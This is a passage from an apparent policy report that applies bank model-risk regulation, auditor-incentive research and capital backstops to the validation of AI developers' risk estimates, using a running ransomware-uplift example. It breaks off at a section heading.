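An assessor can calculate how far incidents like these should move an estimate. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 1%, for an average of 0.19%. The assessor also thinks that incidents of this kind are twice as likely if the risk is 1%. After they occur, the chance that the risk is 1% rises from 10% to about 18%, and the average rises to about 0.26%.

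This calculation depends on how surprising the incidents were, and "very low" doesn't tell readers how many minor incidents to expect. A developer could publish that number with each rating, for example no more than one unauthorized action in 100,000 runs, and later report how many actions and runs there were. Without the number of runs, ten incidents could mean that the model behaves badly or only that the developer used it heavily and looked carefully for incidents.

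### Giving several teams the same case

When there are no outcomes to check an estimate against, regulators can still measure how much it depends on who makes it. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gave 17 large banks the same hypothetical portfolios. For the broadest portfolio, the banks' models implied capital requirements from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, about a threefold difference.

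Supervisors had approved these models, so the differences mostly reflected choices the rules allowed. When the Basel Committee recalculated VaR using the same data period, ten-day scaling and percentile method for every bank, the variation fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the daily gains and losses the banks calculated for identical positions.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) repeats the exercise regularly. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks and compares the lower and upper quartiles of their estimates. The EBA divides the difference between the quartiles by their sum, and these results are converted into ratios in the table.

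| Measure | EBA's dispersion | Upper estimate divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 14% | 1.3 |
| VaR based on a period of financial stress | 27% | 1.7 |
| Losses from defaults and downgrades (the incremental risk charge) | 43% | 2.5 |

When the Basel Committee had banks recalculate the last measure in 2013 at a confidence level below the usual 99.9%, the results were not materially different. This suggests that the rarity of the losses is not the main reason banks disagree more on this measure. The strongest causes the Committee found included the banks' assumptions about how likely borrowers were to default and how closely the borrowers' fortunes were linked. AI assessors have little data for these kinds of inputs.

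Some of the disagreement may come from misreading the case. Banks in the EBA exercise also report what each position is worth today, which should be nearly the same at every bank. For currency positions, the dispersion in these values fell from 19% to 3% in a year, mainly because the EBA clarified how to record one type of contract. Organizers of an AI exercise should likewise begin with questions that have an agreed answer, such as how many attempts the scenario contains. Otherwise they may mistake confusion about the instructions for disagreement about risk.

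AI risk models have had only a small comparison of this kind. Murray and colleagues had human experts and a language model estimate the same ransomware scenario, and the gap between the two total estimates grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. The language model also gave narrower ranges, especially for the more capable systems, which matter most for future releases.

Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models might give very different figures for annual damage but rank the same safeguards in the same order. The shared ranking would be enough to choose a safeguard, but not to decide whether the damage is below $100 million.

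Close agreement does not prove that the teams are right either. The dispersion of VaR in the EBA's exercises fell from 27% in 2021 to 14% in 2025, which could mean that banks' models improved or that they became more alike. The Basel Committee did not want such dispersion to disappear, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way.

To learn which teams are accurate, organizers need at least one case with a known answer. They could build a simulated company network and ask each team how often an AI agent will reach the important servers. Then they could run the agent 400 times, which would measure a true rate of 30% to within about five percentage points. A team that had predicted 5% would have to explain its mistake before others relied on its estimates for attacks that can't be staged.

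## Setting up independent validation and challenge

A second team can find mistakes in a risk estimate, but its findings protect nobody if the developer can ignore them. In 2012, JPMorgan used 40 models that its validators had rejected.

In 2011, US bank regulators described what validators need to be effective, and in April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a looser version. Six months later, leading AI developers began to announce that outside assessors would work inside their companies. Neither version of the guidance applies to AI developers, but both help show what the new assessors have and lack.

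### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly wrote the first version of the guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers any method that turns data or expert judgment into a quantitative estimate. If a bank had estimated its ransomware losses the way the developer in the running example does, its method would have counted as a model.

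Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the design, the data and the judgments behind the model. In the ransomware example, they would ask why the attack has four steps and why the experts put the last one at 0.25.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check that the model still works as intended and compare its results with a benchmark, such as another model.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's estimates with what happened, for example by backtesting.

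A gap between a model and its benchmark should trigger an investigation, but it doesn't prove the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another estimate. A close match is evidence in the model's favor, but the OCC warned banks not to take too much comfort from it.

Effective challenge, the critical review that gets a faulty model changed, depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the right incentives if they gain nothing from approval and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. They are competent if they understand both the mathematics and the business. They have influence if they can restrict a model's use and senior managers back them. The OCC suggested looking for cases in which a validator's findings changed a model, a test that an outsider can also apply to an AI developer.

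The guidance also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that helps them, as happened at JPMorgan nine months later.

Banks were also supposed to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry would give the model's purpose, any restrictions, the dates of its validations and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. Internal auditors were to check that validation took place and that the validators were objective, competent and senior enough to be heard, but not to repeat their work. An auditor who compared JPMorgan's inventory with its validators' decisions should have found the rejected models.

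### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The table compares it with the 2011 version and with a stricter UK regime, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

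| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance that examiners often treated as binding | Explicitly not enforceable | Supervisory expectations, with a yearly self-assessment |
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion | Banks that calculate their capital with their own models |
| Conditions for challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing | Expertise, incentives, standing, and access to the board |
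| Validators' independence | Judged by actions and outcomes | Rigor matters more than structure | Separate reporting lines |
| Use before validation | When data are lacking, or as a temporary exception | Also for "an urgent business need" | Only as a temporary exception that senior managers support |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval | More often for more important models |
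| Model inventory | Expected, with a list of contents | Described as common practice | Expected for the whole firm |
| Internal audit | A detailed list of tasks | Checks whether practices are rigorous and effective | Checks validators' skill and standing and reports to the board |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Covered if a bank uses it as a model |

A US bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the new guidance. The agencies can still act if poor model management breaks the law or leads to unsafe practices, but the bank may already have lost money by then.

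The rule on urgency matters most when a unit has an incentive to get a model approved. Under this rule, a bank that uses a model before validating it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use. This is sensible if an old model has stopped working, but wanting approval also creates urgency. JPMorgan's office could truthfully have said in January 2012 that it had an urgent business need for its new model. A bank or developer that copies this rule should not let the unit that wants the lower estimate decide what is urgent.

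Putting rigor above organizational structure is a smaller change than it appears, because the 2011 guidance already let model developers do some of the validation as long as an independent person reviewed it. A good argument for the new approach is that a separate department can still approve a faulty model, as JPMorgan's did. However, an outsider can check an organization chart in minutes but may need weeks to judge whether a review was rigorous. If regulators stop asking about structure, they have to examine the reviews much more closely.

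The agencies also replaced "incentives" with "independence" in the conditions for challenge. They still mention conflicts of interest, but they dropped the advice about validators' pay. The change would matter at an AI developer, where the safety team may report to a different executive from the product team while everyone on both teams owns shares in the company. The safety team would be formally independent, but its members would still gain from a release.

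Even the definition of a model is narrower: it now requires a "complex" method and excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. Someone could argue that a developer's ransomware estimate no longer counts because it is mostly multiplication, even though changing a few of its inputs can determine whether an AI model is released.

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI applies to the AI systems that banks use, not to ordinary statistical estimates of the harm AI might cause. But a bank that replaced its panel of experts with a language model, as Murray and colleagues did for most of their scenarios, would have no guidance on validating that model.

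### The case for loosening and the case against

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies were responding to their supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modeling. They wanted banks to match their effort to the risk each model poses. The law firm Davis Polk reports that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and that many people found it both too prescriptive and unclear in places. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that this was a particular problem for small community banks. If a bank's three validators spend most of the year documenting low-risk models, they can't study its riskiest one properly.

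In the Compliance Podcast Network's *Banking Regulators Cut Model Risk Guidance*, Tom Fox and Matt Kelly argue that the agencies went too far in replacing 109 pages of detailed expectations with 12 pages of general principles. The 2011 guidance had only 21 pages, so the larger number probably refers to an OCC handbook that the agencies withdrew at the same time. Fox and Kelly's more important objection is that management now decides which models are material, meaning important enough to need close oversight. The incentive to get a model approved can influence that decision as easily as it influences the estimate, because a manager who expects trouble from the validators has a reason to call the model immaterial.

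The UK rules deal with this directly, because validators have to reassess the importance rating of each model they review.

Other critics worry about the gap for AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers now have to work out for themselves how to control AI agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop a wider set of policies that make it harder to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

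In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework that helps its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", a term introduced by an executive order. Even simple technology may need more independent validation when the consequences are more serious. A basic agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

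### What the UK does differently

Under SS1/23, a bank has to name a senior manager who is accountable for how it manages models. Validators have separate reporting lines from the people who build and own the models, and they can take concerns to the board. Where practicable, developers compare a model with a "challenger" that uses different assumptions. If someone adjusts a model's result by hand, decision-makers see the figure with and without the adjustment. In the ransomware example, the leadership would see both $125 million and $94 million.

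The UK definition of a model also includes quantitative methods whose output is a word rather than a number. If an AI developer ran a calculation and published only the rating "low", validators using the UK definition would still have to examine the calculation. Both US versions require the output to be a quantitative estimate.

The PRA has kept AI within these rules. In October 2025, it discussed with 21 firms how to apply them to AI and machine learning (PRA, 2025). Lagan reports in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that the PRA extended the rules to the models banks use for stress tests in April 2026, the same month as the US change.

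The UK rules are clearer about who must be able to object and to whom. But they have been in force for less than three years, which is too short to tell whether they improve banks' models.

### Banks with stronger risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether the standing of risk managers matters. They scored about seventy large US bank holding companies for each year between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives and earned more relative to the chief executive. The score also took into account how experienced the directors on the bank's risk committee were and how often the committee met.

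They measured each bank's risk by its average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in the year. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had smaller losses on such days during the crisis, as well as fewer bad loans and better profits. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower risk and higher profits in the next.

Because these scores were not assigned at random, they may reflect other differences between banks. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid subprime mortgages, in which case the officer deserves little of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which accounts for differences between banks that stay constant. But a new chief executive could change both the risk officer's standing and the bank's strategy in the same year.

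The score also covers only the top level of a bank, so it would not have revealed that the risk managers in one JPMorgan office reported mainly to the head of that office. Still, outsiders can see most of its components, and a reader could ask an AI developer for the same facts: whether the person responsible for risk is one of its senior executives, what that person earns compared with the head of product, and how often the board discusses risk without the chief executive in the room.

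### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomized trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

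- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians visited some of the plants soon afterward and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

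Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant was within a limit when it was not. Firms that audited plants in both groups were more honest where they did not depend on the plant for their fee. Bad incentives therefore explain much of the false reporting, which could be reduced without replacing dishonest firms. The plants also responded by polluting less. Pollution fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

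The trial tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. That is a serious limitation for AI, because nobody can measure the annual harm from an unreleased model the way a technician can remeasure a chimney a week later. An AI regulator could repeat the capability evaluations and check the calculations. It could not check the assumed number of attackers in the same way, so an auditor who wanted to please the developer would have more freedom with that number.

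Gujarat's old system also shows that legally requiring outside audits is not enough, because the plants could still choose their auditors.

### Who can challenge an AI developer now

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

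Two further arrangements rely on auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement implements voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Illinois is the first state to pass a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

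| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the developer can keep out of reports | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Unclear | Narrow redactions, but no veto | None; Anthropic's executives decide |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with each | Unclear | Confidential information; it can also request delays | None; OpenAI's leadership decides |
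| White House Accord | The company | The company | Unclear | No known power |
| Illinois audits | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Unclear | No known power |

The embedded assessors look highly competent. METR's earlier review caught the unanswered question in Anthropic's staff survey, which took a capable reviewer with internal access. But being good at testing AI models doesn't make someone good at estimating the damage criminals do. Someone who can measure whether a model writes good malicious software may know no more than anyone else about how many companies will pay a ransom.

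OpenAI's four assessors each work within an agreed scope. This lets them specialize, but a risk outside all four scopes may go unassessed. OpenAI could make this less likely by asking one assessor to review the whole estimate, including what the other three leave out.

Incentives are harder to judge. METR has in the past declined payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to their models, which is valuable. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back, and one who spends months working with a developer's friendly employees may start to see the company's problems as they do.

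Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is too generous. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, because they work for a regulator with legal powers. Even with those powers, working on site is not enough. The OCC had examiners inside JPMorgan in 2012, and they did not stop the London Whale trades.

The auditors under the Accord start from a weaker position because each company hires its own, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat unless the companies agree to give up that choice. The companies must also choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check, because minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due. Illinois has more time, and companies can't simply withdraw from its law as they can from a voluntary agreement.

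All four arrangements are weakest on influence. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the prospect of a critical report may persuade a developer to delay a release. For OpenAI's assessors, that effect depends on how long the company can delay publication. If a model comes out in March and the report in June, the report can't affect the first three months of use. A yearly audit has the same problem when a company releases several models a year. Any developer could strengthen these arrangements by promising not to release a model until its assessors have published at least their main conclusion.

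Redactions are easier to handle. A developer has good reasons to remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The assessor should still be able to state how many passages the developer removed and whether the public version supports the same conclusion as the full one.

A reader also needs to know how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of limited length to continuous checks meant to work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. Labels like these would make it harder to present a two-week review as a year of close inspection.

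### A second estimate for the ransomware model

The developer in the running example now relies on customer vetting to keep out a quarter of attackers, which puts its estimate of the harm at $94 million a year, just under the $100 million limit. A second team should estimate the same harm before the release.

The developer should pay a fixed fee into a fund run by a regulator or another independent body. That body then picks the second team at random from a list of qualified organizations, leaving out any that own shares in the developer or have recently worked for it. Embedded assessors can help the second team find test results and internal records, but they should not make the second estimate, because they have worked beside the first team for months.

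Random assignment requires a reasonably long list of evaluators, and today that list would be short. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Until there are more evaluators, the fund could build each team from individual experts at several organizations.

The second team gets the release plan, the test results and the incident data, but not the developer's estimate, and it chooses its own experts. Both teams give their figures to the fund before either sees the other's. As in Gujarat, the fund has someone else repeat a random sample of the tests, and holds back part of the second team's fee until it has the results.

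The two teams will probably disagree, even if both are honest. If each team's estimate has an independent error of half an order of magnitude, as assumed earlier, the two estimates will differ by more than a factor of three about half the time. The fund therefore needs a rule for handling disagreement before it opens the estimates. The table compares three rules for a plan at three times the limit and a plan at a third of it.

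| Figure compared with the limit | Chance of approving a plan with $300 million of true harm | Chance of refusing a plan with $33 million of true harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's estimate alone | 17% | 17% |
| The average of the two, on a logarithmic scale | 9% | 9% |
| The higher of the two | 3% | 31% |

The developer can manipulate the average by submitting a low estimate. If the second team estimates $400 million, a developer's estimate of $20 million brings the average down to $89 million. Using the higher estimate instead means the developer gains nothing from an unreasonably low one, because the plan also has to satisfy the second team. However low the developer's estimate is, the chance of wrongly approving the $300 million plan can't exceed the second team's 17%.

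This protection depends on the teams making different mistakes. If they share experts or benchmarks and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both estimates for the $300 million plan are below the limit rises from 3% to about 7%.

Using the higher figure would hold up almost a third of the plans that are well within the limit, so it should apply only until someone has investigated the difference. Suppose the second team estimates $133 million and disagrees with the developer about only two inputs. It thinks attackers with the model will get past a company's defenses 55% of the time instead of 50%, and that vetting will keep out only a tenth of attackers.

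| Inputs used | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| The developer's for both | $94 million |
| The second team's for vetting only | $112.5 million |
| The second team's for defenses only | $111 million |
| The second team's for both | $133 million |

The developer has to be right about both inputs to be within the limit. The fund should appoint a referee who gains nothing from the release, and the referee should settle each input separately. The referee and the two teams agree on the tests in advance, and nobody recalculates the total until the referee has settled both inputs.

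To test the vetting, the fund could have people apply for access under 100 false identities. The developer expects to turn away about 25 of them and the second team expects about 10, a difference large enough to detect. Real criminals may be more patient than hired testers, or may steal a genuine customer's account, so a good result would still leave some uncertainty about how well the vetting works against them. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 55% one against current security software takes about 800 trials, but the developer can automate them.

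If the referee can't decide by an agreed date, the higher estimate should be used. The published assessment should give both original estimates, the test results and the referee's reasons. Once a year, an auditor should check whether the teams submitted their estimates separately and whether a second estimate has ever changed a release plan. If none has after many disagreements, the second team probably has no influence.

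Suppose the tests support the developer on vetting and the second team on defenses. The estimate would then be $111 million, and the developer still couldn't release the model as planned. It would have to strengthen its vetting enough to keep out about a third of attackers, and the fund would have to test the vetting again.

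## Choosing decision rules that hold when the estimate is wrong

A second team and a referee can correct an estimate only if one of them notices the error, and they may share a blind spot, as banks' risk models did before 2007. After the crisis, bank regulators therefore relied more on backstops, which are simple rules that limit a bank's risk regardless of its own model's estimate.

### Four backstops for banks

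The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by the total of its assets and some off-balance-sheet commitments. It doesn't depend on how risky the assets are, so a bank can't improve it by changing a risk model. UBS regarded its $50 billion of super-senior tranches as nearly riskless. A 3% leverage ratio, the international minimum today, would have required $1.5 billion of capital against them, far less than they lost. But each additional $1 billion of tranches would have required $30 million of capital instead of almost nothing.

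An output floor limits how far a bank can lower its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. The bank calculates them with its models and again with a standard formula, and the total it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard result. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains the final UK rules, cites the Basel Committee's concern about a "worrying degree of variability" in these calculations.

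In a stress test, supervisors invent a severe recession or market crash and estimate how much each bank would lose. If a US bank's capital would fall from 13% of its risk-weighted assets to 9%, it needs a buffer of roughly four percentage points on top of its minimum. US supervisors run the models themselves, so a bank can't choose settings that lower its estimated losses, but a mistake in the supervisors' models affects every bank at once.

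Finally, a trading desk whose model fails its tests has to switch to the standard formula, which generally requires more capital.

### What a floor changes

Suppose the standard formula gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its capital requirement is 10% of the total it uses.

| Result of the bank's model | Capital without a floor | Capital with a 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |
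| $75 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $60 billion | $6 billion | $7.25 billion |
| $40 billion | $4 billion | $7.25 billion |

If a bank lowers its estimate from $90 billion to $60 billion, it saves $3 billion of capital without a floor and $1.75 billion with one. The floor limits the gain from shading the estimate but doesn't eliminate it, because lowering the estimate further saves nothing more.

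The floor applies to the whole bank, so it is a weak check on any one unit. In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office hoped its own model would cut its risk-weighted assets by about $19 billion. If a bank had risk-weighted assets of $1,000 billion under the standard formula and $800 billion under its own models, the same cut would leave $781 billion. That is well above the floor of $725 billion, so the floor would not limit the cut.

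An AI regulator could copy the floor by publishing standard inputs for common scenarios. If the standard ransomware estimate were $125 million, the floor would be about $91 million, and the understated estimate of $94 million would still pass. A floor protects against large understatements, but when the true estimate is just above the limit, a small understatement is enough to bring it under.

### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

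| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Loosened in April 2026 | 3%, with an extra amount for the largest banks | 3.25%, not counting deposits at central banks |
| Output floor | None in the proposed rules | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Starts in January 2027 and reaches 72.5% in 2030 |
| Stress tests | Every year, with results averaged over two years | Every two years | Every two years |
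| New tests for trading-desk models | Proposed, with a three-year transition for one test | Postponed to 2027 at the earliest | From January 2028 |

The UK dates come from A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026) and PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1*.

The largest US banks now have to calculate their capital requirement in two ways and meet the stricter result. In March 2026 regulators proposed a single calculation without an output floor. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), the standard result would instead become a cap on the requirement for market risk. If the standard formula gives $100 billion, a bank whose model gives $60 billion would use $60 billion, and one whose model gives $120 billion would use $100 billion.

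Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) adds that for three years a trading desk would not lose permission to use its model if it failed the test that compares the model's daily profits with the desk's actual ones.

The proposal is less of a retreat than it looks, because it would also stop banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk. Banks would keep their models only for trading, where they can be tested against daily results. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Vice Chair Michelle Bowman called the end of credit-risk models the most significant departure from the international rules and said it raises US requirements.

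Overall, though, Federal Reserve staff estimated that this proposal and related changes would lower capital requirements by about $117 billion, slightly less than 6% of the banking system's capital. They expected an "immaterial" increase in the probability of bank failures. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. Jones Day reports that he called the reduction for the largest banks "unnecessary and unwise" and feared an international race to the bottom. The Federal Reserve has scheduled its final vote for December 10, 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

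Part of the disagreement is about whether two rules should require capital for the same risk. The proposal raises capital requirements for trading risk, and the Federal Reserve largely offset the increase by lowering the trading losses projected in its stress test, which covers the same risk. Holding capital twice for one risk is wasteful if both calculations are right. But every backstop overlaps with the rule it backs up, so removing the overlap also removes some protection against an error in either calculation.

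The Federal Reserve changed its stress test in September. It will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders can then find mistakes, but banks can also learn which positions the test penalizes least. Averaging the results over two years makes requirements steadier but slower to respond. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3% to 5%, its buffer rises only to 4% in the first year.

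### Simple rules or better models

Citing the London Whale case, Senator Carl Levin urged regulators to favor simplicity and consider requiring standard models for calculating capital. His letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs also called for reversing the burden of proof, so that a bank could not use an unconventional technique until it had shown that the results were at least as accurate and reliable as before.

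Behn and colleagues also favor simpler and more transparent rules, because they found that German banks' default estimates were too low where those estimates determined capital requirements. They add that the complex approach gave large banks a competitive advantage. Only large banks could afford it, and those that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. Requiring elaborate AI risk models could similarly favor the largest developers.

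The main objection is that a crude rule encourages firms to take risks it doesn't measure. Under a 3% leverage ratio, $100 million of US government bonds requires as much capital as $100 million of risky loans. A bank at its limit will prefer the loans because they pay more interest. Retail Banker International reported that US regulators loosened the ratio partly for this reason. Bowman, who supported the change, says banks have since used the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*).

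Finer standard categories have the same problem on a smaller scale. Under the US proposal, a loan to an investment-grade company counts at 65% of its value, and other corporate loans count at 100%. A loan to a company just below investment grade therefore requires as much capital as a loan to one close to default. The bank also uses its own ratings to decide which companies are investment grade. If the capital requirement is 10%, moving a $100 million loan into the better category lowers the required capital by $3.5 million, so the bank still has an incentive to inflate its ratings, even without a formal model.

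Floors also give banks less reason to pay for better models. As long as a model's result stays below the floor, correcting the model doesn't change the bank's requirement. In the example above, a bank that spent a year improving its model and raised the result from $60 billion to $70 billion would need the same $7.25 billion. It would still want a good model for its own trading decisions, however.

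Levin's burden of proof is attractive for changes near a limit, but it is harder to apply to AI. A developer with no record of outcomes can't easily show that a new method is more accurate, so a strict version of the rule might keep a bad first method in place.

His letter also shows that a simple limit achieves little when nobody enforces it. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had five risk limits and warning levels, but none of them automatically stopped a trade. Its derivatives portfolio caused more than 330 breaches of them in the first four months of 2012. The office exceeded one limit, on losses from changes in credit prices, for 71 trading days in a row. Ina Drew, the head of the office, replied "I have no memory of this limit" when staff told her about a breach of it.

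### Penalties too small to bring out the truth

A third option is to let firms use their own models but penalize them when their risk estimates prove too low. In Sizova's model, a bank that reports less risk needs less capital now but may face a penalty later, so it will report truthfully only if the expected penalty outweighs the saving. The best penalty in the model is highest for the banks that report the least risk, because they save the most capital.

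Actual penalties were much weaker, and seven of the 19 banks in her sample never faced one. The banks reported an average ten-day VaR of just over $150 million, which implies a basic capital requirement of about $450 million. Penalties added at least $13 million to that on average, while lowering reported VaR by 20% would have cut the requirement by about $90 million. The comparison is rough, since the average includes banks that did not understate their risk, and supervisors can do more than raise a multiplier.

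Banks responded only slightly to bad results. One more exception in the past year raised a bank's chance of switching to a stricter model in a given quarter by about three percentage points. Most of the 98 model changes Sizova found lowered capital requirements. After US regulators required more detailed reporting in 2013, US banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions.

Her model also has a limit that matters for AI: no penalty can exceed what the bank is able to pay.

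### Capability thresholds that ignore the estimate

For AI, the closest equivalent of a leverage ratio is a capability threshold that applies regardless of the risk estimate. Suppose a developer must restrict a model to vetted customers if people using it complete the whole ransomware attack in more than 3% of realistic trials. The model in the running example reaches 4.5%, so the restriction applies, and it would still apply if the risk estimate assumed fewer attempts or lower average damage.

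The threshold should cover the whole attack rather than each step separately. A rule that allowed an AI model to raise the chance of success at each step by up to 15 percentage points would permit this model, which raises no step's chance by more than ten.

Even then, the rule doesn't account for the number of attempts. A model that reached a 2.9% success rate would pass, but if it were so cheap that criminals made 10,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, 290 attacks would succeed. The rule would also impose the same restrictions on a model that only helps criminals as on one that helps defenders far more than criminals. It works best as a minimum requirement alongside the estimate.

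The date of the test matters too. US regulators want to replace some year-end measurements of the largest banks with averages, because measuring on a single date gives banks a reason to shrink temporarily. A developer that tests a model once before release can give it better tools a week later, so the developer should repeat the test whenever the tools change.

### Limits on the upper end of the range

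A developer could also compare the limit with a pessimistic estimate instead of the average. In the running example with independent errors, the average is $125 million, and there is at least a 90% chance that the harm is no more than $211 million. If the developer has to use the $211 million figure, the three edits no longer bring the estimate under the limit, because they lower it only to about $159 million.

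This rule gives developers a reason to gather better evidence, because narrowing the range through trials may get a release approved even if the best estimate stays the same. But an assessor who wants approval can report a narrower range without any evidence. SaferAI's language model also gave narrower ranges than human experts did.

To prevent this, a regulator could set a minimum width for the uncertainty range, based on how much independent teams' estimates usually differ. If their typical error is half an order of magnitude, the 90% figure is about 4.4 times the middle estimate, and only plans with a middle estimate below about $23 million would pass. That may be appropriate for a catastrophe, but for ransomware it would block many plans whose harm is well within the limit.

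### A safety factor of 1.5

A simpler rule is to multiply every estimate by a fixed factor before comparing it with the limit. With a factor of 1.5, the basic multiplier in the newer Basel rules, the shaded estimate of $94 million becomes $141 million and exceeds the limit, without anyone having to prove that the edits were biased.

The factor works less well when the estimate is accurate. If the developer makes no edits but keeps out a quarter of attackers through vetting, its estimate is also $94 million, and this plan fails too. To pass, the vetting would have to keep out about 47% of attackers. The factor lowers the effective limit from $100 million to $67 million, so the developer has to abandon or change every plan with an accurate estimate between those figures.

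Suppose a plan would cause $80 million of harm and save customers $300 million each year. With the factor, the developer can't go ahead, and a six-month delay costs customers $150 million in savings to avoid $40 million of harm.

The table shows the effect when one team's estimate has a random error of half an order of magnitude, as in the earlier examples.

| | No factor | Factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
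| Chance of approving a plan with $300 million of true harm | 17% | 10% |
| The same, if the assessors also lower their estimate by 25% | 24% | 15% |
| Chance of refusing a plan with $33 million of true harm | 17% | 27% |

A factor of 1.5 more than offsets shading of 25%, but it also blocks more safe plans. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. Mistakenly releasing a model that helps people build a biological weapon could be irreversible, while a mistaken refusal usually causes a delay.

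Assessors who know about the factor may shade their estimates more. To get the running example under the limit, they could cut attempts to 800, the average damage to $4 million and the last step to 0.22. The estimate would then be $63 million, or $94 million after applying the factor. But these cuts are much larger than the original three, so a reviewer would be more likely to show that the evidence doesn't support them. The developer also has to keep the limit where it was, because raising it to $150 million when introducing the factor would cancel the factor's effect.

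The factor can rise after failed tests, as the traffic-light multiplier does for banks. Sizova's work suggests that the increase has to be large. Suppose a developer reports half the true harm and a later test exposes this half the time. To cancel the advantage of underreporting, the factor has to average 3, so it must rise from 1.5 to 4.5 after a failed test. An honest developer that failed by bad luck could then release only plans with estimates below about $22 million. If the test always exposed underreporting, the factor would have to rise only to 3, so better tests allow smaller penalties.

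Sizova's model also suggests a larger increase for a developer that reported $20 million than for one that reported $90 million, if both turn out to have caused $200 million of harm.

### Staged release with fixed stopping conditions

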